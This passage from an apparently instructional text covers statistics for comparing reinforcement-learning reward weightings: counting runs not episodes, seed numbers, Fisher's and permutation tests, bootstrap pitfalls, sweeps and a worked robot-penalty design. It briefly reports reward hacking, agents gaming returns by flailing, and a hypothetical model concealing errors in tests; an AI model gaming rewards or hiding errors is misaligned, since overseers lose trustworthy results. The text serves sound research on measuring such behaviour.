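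Comparing weightings requires tuning the settings for each one on its own proxy return. Choosing the settings that produce the least reckless robot would build the conclusion into the experiment. Engineers who want to know the effect of changing one number in an existing system should instead keep the other settings fixed and report that they did.

Poor training can also make a reward look safer than it is. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested variants of a method for preventing reward hacking and found no hacking in pilot runs where the agent learned from a trained model of approval. But those runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and the paper warns that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". Researchers can guard against this by reporting how well each agent performs the intended task alongside how often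 it hacks the reward.

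## Statistical comparison of weightings

Researchers compare two reward weightings by comparing two groups of training runs, one for each weighting. Most errors come from counting something other than runs as the sample, or from summaries that hide what some runs did.

### Counting runs, not episodes

Suppose engineers train *S* robots on one weighting and test each on *E* trips. The variance of the average over all the trips combines the between-run variance with the evaluation variance, which is a single robot's variance from trip to trip:

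between-run variance / *S* + evaluation variance / (*S* × *E*)

More trips shrink only the second part, because all the trips of one robot share whatever luck its seed brought. Invented standard deviations of 10 points between runs and 30 points between trips give:

| Robots | Trips per robot | Total trips | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 5.8 |
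| 12 | 25 | 300 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 3.0 |

Increasing the number of trips from 300 to 30,000 barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 300 trips over 12 robots almost halves it. Treating the 30,000 trips as independent would give a standard error of 0.2, which is about thirty times too small.

Evaluation noise can be large when tests are short. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across 20 evaluation seeds for each of nine fixed models. One of its tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model answers each question independently, the standard deviation on that test cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so the largest reported figures may be ranges rather than standard deviations.

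### Ten identical runs in two groups

In a well-known demonstration of seed variation, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with the policy-gradient algorithm TRPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves were far apart, although the groups differed only in their seeds.

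Henderson and colleagues report *t* = −9.09 and *p* = 0.0016 for an average two-sample *t*-test over the whole of training. They most likely ran a separate test at each point in training and averaged the results, because these numbers don't fit a single test. In a single test on ten final scores, a *t* of that size gives a *p*-value of about 0.00002. A test that pooled all the points on the curves as independent observations would give an even smaller *p*-value.

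An average of *p*-values is not a *p*-value, and the many points on a curve add little evidence, since a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next. A permutation test on one score per run gives a more defensible limit on how small the *p*-value can be. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided split cannot have a *p*-value below 1/126, or 0.008. The figure of 0.0016 overstates how unusual the split was. The split still shows that averages of five runs can differ widely without any difference in the training setup. When Henderson and colleagues compared different algorithms, they used one final return per run, which is the right unit.

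Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a similar warning with a valid unit. They compared two algorithms whose true performance was the same, using five seeds each. They used Welch's *t*-test, which divides the difference between two averages by

√(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *s* is a group's standard deviation over runs and *n* is its number of runs. The result was *p* = 0.031, and a 95% interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points. A sound test at the 5% level produces a false alarm like this in one comparison out of twenty, so the case doesn't discredit the test. It does show that a significant result from five seeds can be wrong.

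### Yes-or-no outcomes

Fisher's exact test can compare two weightings when each run either shows a behaviour or doesn't. Suppose all three robots trained with a low penalty are reckless, and none of the three trained with a high penalty is. If the penalty made no difference, any three of the six robots would be equally likely to be the reckless ones. Two of the 20 possible sets of three separate the groups completely, one in each direction, so the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three runs per weighting, the *p*-value therefore can't fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. With four runs per weighting, there are 70 possible sets, and complete separation gives a *p*-value of 2/70, or 0.029.

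| Runs per weighting | Reckless runs, low penalty | Reckless runs, high penalty | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.023 |

With four runs per weighting, a single exception among the eight runs raises the *p*-value from 0.029 to 0.14. This design can therefore reliably detect a difference only if the weighting determines the behaviour almost completely.

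If no run shows the behaviour, its true rate may still be substantial. When the rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a behaviour appears in none of ten runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 26%, and bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 runs without the behaviour. By the same formula, researchers need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 500. Most experiments therefore have too few runs to reliably detect oddities like the one maze agent in 512.

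These bounds apply only to the unit that researchers counted. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that none of 1,000 reasoning traces from untuned models was in Greek, and derived an upper bound of 0.3% from the rule of three, which approximates the bound as 3/*n*. That bound applies to the same models on similar questions, and a newly trained model could reason in Greek more often.

### How many seeds a difference in scores needs

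For scores, a short derivation gives the number of runs. Let σ be the standard deviation over seeds, the same for both weightings, and let Δ be the true difference between them. With *n* runs per weighting, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of experiments to pass that mark, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So

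Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/*n*)

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs per weighting

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to language models whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds. Detecting a 2-point gain takes 15.7 × 2.5² = 98.1 runs per weighting, which rounds up to the book's figure of 99. A 3-point gain needs 44 runs and a 5-point gain needs 16. (With so few runs, a *t*-test needs 17 instead of 16.) Verma states in a table caption that three runs are enough to support a 5-point gain, but this contradicts both the table and the formula. With three runs per weighting, a *t*-test would detect such a gain only about 16% of the time.

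Verma rightly stresses that σ must come from independent runs. Neither the variation between successive checkpoints of one run nor the sampling error of a test set measures how much results vary between runs.

The σ to use also differs greatly between projects. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks with three seeds for each of three test-coverage settings. The standard deviation of the pass rate across seeds was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used supervised fine-tuning for its seed experiment, and the three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 4 runs per weighting if σ is 1 point and 76 if it is 4.4.

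Three runs are too few to estimate σ well. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval for σ around the estimate of 4.4 is 2.3 to 27.7. For the project's largest effect, 6.3 points, the formula then gives anywhere from 3 to 304 runs per recipe. The researchers also suggest that roughly one run in three fails in this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Ten pilot runs would narrow the interval for σ to between 0.69 and 1.83 times the estimate.

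Reducing σ also reduces the number of runs needed. Verma reports that training with a compressed 4-bit version of a model cut the standard deviation to about a third and the required seeds from 56 to about 7. This is worthwhile only if the compressed model responds to the weighting in the same way as the original. Otherwise the results, however precise, won't apply to the original model.

### Bootstrap intervals and trimmed averages

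A bootstrap interval estimates uncertainty without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. To compare two weightings, researchers draw runs at random from each group, with replacement, until each new group is as large as the original. They record the difference between the new groups' averages and repeat this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these differences. Researchers must draw whole runs, because drawing individual episodes would repeat the error of treating episodes as independent samples.

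This resampling method works badly with very few runs. Three runs give 27 equally likely resamples, of which one contains only the lowest run and another only the highest. Each has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the "95%" interval for the average extends from the lowest run to the highest. If scores are symmetric around their true average, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

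Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, also found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of those runs to see how often published comparisons might mislead. Even 50 runs left considerable uncertainty about an algorithm's median score over games. They recommend reporting intervals and the size of the difference instead of calling it significant or not. By that reasoning, a *p*-value of 0.10 from a comparison with three runs on each side is not evidence that the penalty has no effect.

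Researchers should calculate an interval for the difference between two weightings' averages, because checking whether their separate intervals overlap is too strict. If both averages have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.77.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean and less noisy than the median, which makes it useful for summarising typical performance over many games. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) adopted it, citing its lower sensitivity to outlying seeds.

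The outlying seeds may be the most important result when a researcher wants to know whether a weighting sometimes produces a dangerous policy. Suppose 20 robots trained on weighting A include 18 with a true return of 8 and two reckless ones with a true return of 2, while all 20 trained on weighting B have a true return of 8. The ordinary means are 7.4 and 8, but both interquartile means are 8. Bootstrapping the interquartile mean doesn't reveal the reckless runs either. A resample's interquartile mean falls below 8 only if the resample contains at least six reckless runs, which happens 1.1% of the time, so A's 95% interval runs from 8 to 8. A researcher who reports the interquartile mean should therefore also report the worst runs and the share of runs below a fixed safety threshold.

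### Plotting results run by run

Two-peaked results can also mislead an ordinary *t*-test. Suppose three robots trained on one weighting all score close to 8, and three trained on another all score close to 2. The spread within each group is tiny, so the *t*-test gives a *p*-value near zero, but Fisher's test gives 0.10. If both weightings produced each kind of robot half the time, all the high scorers would still fall in one group and all the low scorers in the other in 2 of the 64 equally likely outcomes, or about 3% of the time. The *t*-test's *p*-value is too small because neither group happens to contain both kinds of robot, so the estimated spread leaves out the main source of variation.

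A plot with one dot per run usually shows the problem. For two reward terms, each run's returns can be plotted with one term on each axis and a colour for each weighting. Clusters then indicate different policies, and researchers can see whether a new weighting moved every run a little or moved some runs from one cluster to another. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a related plot, the performance profile, which shows the share of runs that score above each threshold. If the distribution of scores has two peaks, the profile has two steep drops with a flat stretch between them.

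Averages over seeds can also hide whether outcomes vary between policies or within them. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 50 seeds on a small medical gridworld and gave 95% bootstrap intervals. With standard Q-learning, the simulated patient stayed in the untreated phase in 58% of test episodes. That average could come from 29 agents that always leave the patient in that phase and 21 that never do, or from 50 agents that each do so 58% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires each agent's rate.

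Researchers also need to watch what the policies in each cluster do. In a swimming task, Henderson and colleagues found agents that curled up and flailed instead of swimming, yet earned returns of about 130. Their learning curves looked like those of successful training, and the failure was visible only in the videos.

### Measuring where the variance comes from

Whether to add seeds, test episodes or test environments depends on which contributes the most variance. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured this in *Memory or a Clock?* using XLand-MiniGrid, where an agent that sees only nearby squares has to find and pick up a red ball. The experiment compared a network with memory (an LSTM) to a smaller one without memory (an MLP), using the same 30 seeds for both. It tested every trained network on 64 maps, then repeated the test three times with the network and maps unchanged. Differences between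 repeats come only from evaluation noise, so the remaining variance can be divided among seeds, maps and combinations of the two.

| Measure | Share of variance between runs due to evaluation noise | Seeds to detect a 10-point gap, one evaluation | Seeds with three evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 25% | 11 | 9 |
| Average success during training | 19% | 3 | 2 |
| Whether the agent "acquired" the task | 76% | 93 | 46 |

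For final success, repeated testing saves only two seeds because most of the variance comes from training. The yes-or-no label for whether an agent "acquired" the task is much noisier. An agent qualified if its success reached a threshold, normally 75%, at two successive checkpoints, each tested on 32 maps. Replaying the same checkpoints with new random numbers changed the label for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Such a label works well when policies fall into distinct clusters, but many of these runs were close to the threshold. The average over training needs the fewest seeds, but it measures how fast an agent learns as well as how good it becomes. The gap between the networks was 5.8 points on that measure and 25.1 points on final success.

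Sharing seeds seems to have done little to reduce the variation in the difference between the LSTM and the MLP. The final success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP, so the difference between unrelated runs of the two would have a standard deviation of 12.0. The reported interval for the paired gap, 20.8 to 29.5 points, implies about the same standard deviation.

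Reveron-Fonseca concludes that three seeds could have detected a gap of about 20 points, but the formula behind this estimate is unreliable for so few runs. The study uses a stricter significance test for its later experiments. This test reverses the signs of the per-seed differences in every possible combination and counts how many combinations give an average at least as extreme as the real one. With *n* seeds, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/2ⁿ, so three seeds cannot give a value below 0.25, and at least six are needed to get below 0.05.

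If researchers want to generalise beyond the 64 test maps, they must add the variance between maps, divided by the number of maps, to the variance of the estimated gap. Training more seeds does not reduce this added term. Estimating the gap to within 5 points would then take 178 seeds instead of 21, and testing on more maps would be far more efficient.

A reliable difference can also have an unexpected cause. The LSTM beat or matched the MLP on all 30 seeds, but most of its advantage came from using its memory to track elapsed time, which mattered because the reward shrank with time and episodes had a fixed limit. In follow-up experiments on new maps, Reveron-Fonseca gave a memoryless network of the LSTM's size the current time step as an extra input. Its success rate rose from 65% to 92%, within about 3 points of the LSTM's. Similarly, a well-replicated difference between two collision penalties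 could come from the larger penalty's effect on the size of the updates.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) examined how the number of seeds affects comparisons of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks and calculated the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the average score. It fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. They conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and used ten for their main results. But on the hardest tasks, the half-width with ten seeds was still about 30%, which is too wide to separate weightings whose results differ by 10%.

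On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. If one run in five fails, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all succeed. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a weighting gives consistent results.

### Sweeps over many weightings

To map how behaviour depends on a coefficient, researchers train with a range of values. If they don't know the right order of magnitude, they should space the values by equal ratios, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and add zero as a control. An evenly spaced grid from 0.25 to 1 could miss every value at which behaviour switches, as may have happened with the length rewards tested on DeepSeek-R1-7B. Tomilin and colleagues trained one algorithm with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit lost more reward than loosening it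 gained. Three settings can reveal an asymmetry like this but are too few to locate a sudden change.

After a coarse sweep, most of the remaining runs should go near the apparent switch points. If *w* is the weight on speed, a common model for the share of reckless runs is logistic regression:

*P*(reckless) = 1/(1 + exp(−*k*(*w* − *w*₀)))

Here *w*₀ is the weight at which half the runs are reckless, and *k* determines how abrupt the change is. The invented learner from the earlier switch-point example has *w*₀ = 2/3 and *k* = 30. At *w* = 0.5, fewer than 1% of its runs are reckless, so another run there nearly always gives the expected result. A run at the switch point gives about 38 times as much information about *w*₀.

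If the engineers can do 40 runs and spread them evenly over weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the standard error of *w*₀ is about 0.03. If they spread only 20 runs that way and put the other 20 at 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, it falls to about 0.02. Both figures are approximate because they come from a large-sample formula. If every run below some weight is balanced and every run above it is reckless, *k* has no finite estimate, and the engineers should report the two weights on either side of the change.

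Fitting a straight line can hide the weighting's effect on true return. In the three-policy example, an ideal learner's true return at weights 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, is 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 and 2. The best straight line rises by 1.2 points over that range and explains less than 2% of the variance, although the weighting completely determines the true return. A trend test is better suited to the measured speed return than to the true return, because raising the weight on speed can never lower an ideal learner's speed return.

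Sweeps also make false positives more likely. Five weightings make ten pairs, and if the weightings don't actually differ, testing each pair at the 5% level gives about a 29% chance of at least one significant result. Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so ten tests need *p*-values below 0.005. Complete separation between two groups of five gives 0.008, which would no longer be significant. Holm's correction is less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Engineers can save many runs by choosing one or two main comparisons before training and describing the rest as exploratory.

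Researchers should also choose the outcome measure in advance. Verma compared four ways to stabilise the training of a language model. COMBO had the highest validation accuracy at step 40 but came fourth on training reward over 100 steps, where GSPO was highest. Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting an algorithm's best score during training, instead of its final score, could change the results by more than the difference between algorithms. *Correctness vs Efficiency* reported pass rates of 61.7% and 61.6% for two test-coverage settings at 32 billion parameters, but the settings differed in whether programs failed by giving wrong answers or by exceeding resource limits. A planned comparison of pass rates alone would have missed this, but looking at every measure and reporting the largest difference would have overstated the evidence.

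The plan can also state how large a difference would matter. Reveron-Fonseca decided beforehand that memory would count as important only if the LSTM beat the memoryless network with the clock by at least 15 points. The gap of 3.3 points was statistically significant after Holm's correction (*p* = 0.041), but it was below that threshold.

### When only one large run is affordable

Researchers who train a large model only once can describe how that model behaves, but not what its reward weighting usually produces. For example, they could report that "the model trained with this weighting concealed errors in 12% of tests", but not that "this weighting makes models conceal errors".

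If similar runs provide a good estimate of σ, it gives a rough standard for comparing two single runs, whose difference has a standard error of σ√2. If σ is 5 points, the difference must exceed 14 points to fall outside the range that seeds alone produce 95% of the time. Researchers can estimate σ by repeating the experiment on smaller models, but larger models may have a different spread. The spread was smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, whereas Feng and colleagues found a 32-billion-parameter model whose admissions of failure varied enormously between runs. Researchers can also continue one large run several times from a saved checkpoint, which takes less compute than starting again but misses any variation that arose before the checkpoint.

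Five training runs can all use one weighting, or each can use a different one. To test whether a penalty changes behaviour at all, five different penalties can be the better choice. The five outcomes have 120 possible orders, so if collisions fall at every increase in the penalty, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/120, or 0.017. This result supports a general trend but gives little information about any one penalty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* benefited from a similar approach. Its comparisons of single runs no longer held once seed variation was discovered, but a 6.9-point difference between training recipes still did, because it drew on 15 separately trained models and had a permutation *p*-value of 0.0008.

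### A worked design for two weightings

Suppose the parcel company wants to know whether raising the collision penalty from 10 to 60 points makes reckless robots less common. Before the main experiment, the engineers train ten robots with each penalty. They check that the new coefficient changes the updates, look for clusters in the return vectors and watch several trips from each cluster. Six of the ten robots trained with the low penalty are reckless, compared with two of the ten trained with the high penalty.

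The engineers then specify the main outcome, counting a robot as reckless if it averages more than 0.3 collisions per trip over 500 test trips. The courtyard sprinters average about 0.5 and the service-road robots about 0.1. With 500 trips, the standard error of a sprinter's rate is about 0.02, so evaluation noise should rarely change a label. The engineers also record the share of parcels each robot delivers, so that they don't count robots that never leave the depot as safe.

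If the true rates are 60% and 20%, the engineers need 28 runs per penalty for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, based on the standard formula for comparing two proportions, adjusted for Fisher's test. They choose 30. With ten runs per penalty, the chance would be about 25%. Because the pilot rates are uncertain, they also check that a smaller difference would not be important enough to justify a larger experiment.

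The engineers train 60 new robots with 60 different seeds and leave the pilot robots out of the analysis. Separate seeds make the runs independent, as Fisher's test requires. They run the two penalties in random order on the same machines, so that a software update or a faulty GPU does not systematically affect one group more than the other. If a machine fails, they restart the run with the same seed. If training breaks down, they keep the run in the results, because one penalty may cause more breakdowns than the other. They wait for all 60 runs to finish before testing for a difference. Testing five times along the way and stopping at the first *p*-value below 0.05 would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

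Two possible results illustrate the analysis:

| Reckless, penalty 10 | Reckless, penalty 60 | Difference | 95% interval | Fisher's *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 37 points | 12 to 56 points | 0.008 |
| 14 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 13 points | −11 to 36 points | 0.43 |

In the first case, the engineers can say that the higher penalty made recklessness less common with this algorithm in this simulator, although the reduction could be modest or very large. They would still have to check its effect on deliveries before adopting it. The rate of 7 reckless robots out of 30 is also still unsafe. In the second case, they can't say that the penalty has no effect, because the interval includes a reduction of 36 points. They could plan a larger experiment with new seeds, or look for a reward that separates the two kinds of robot more clearly.
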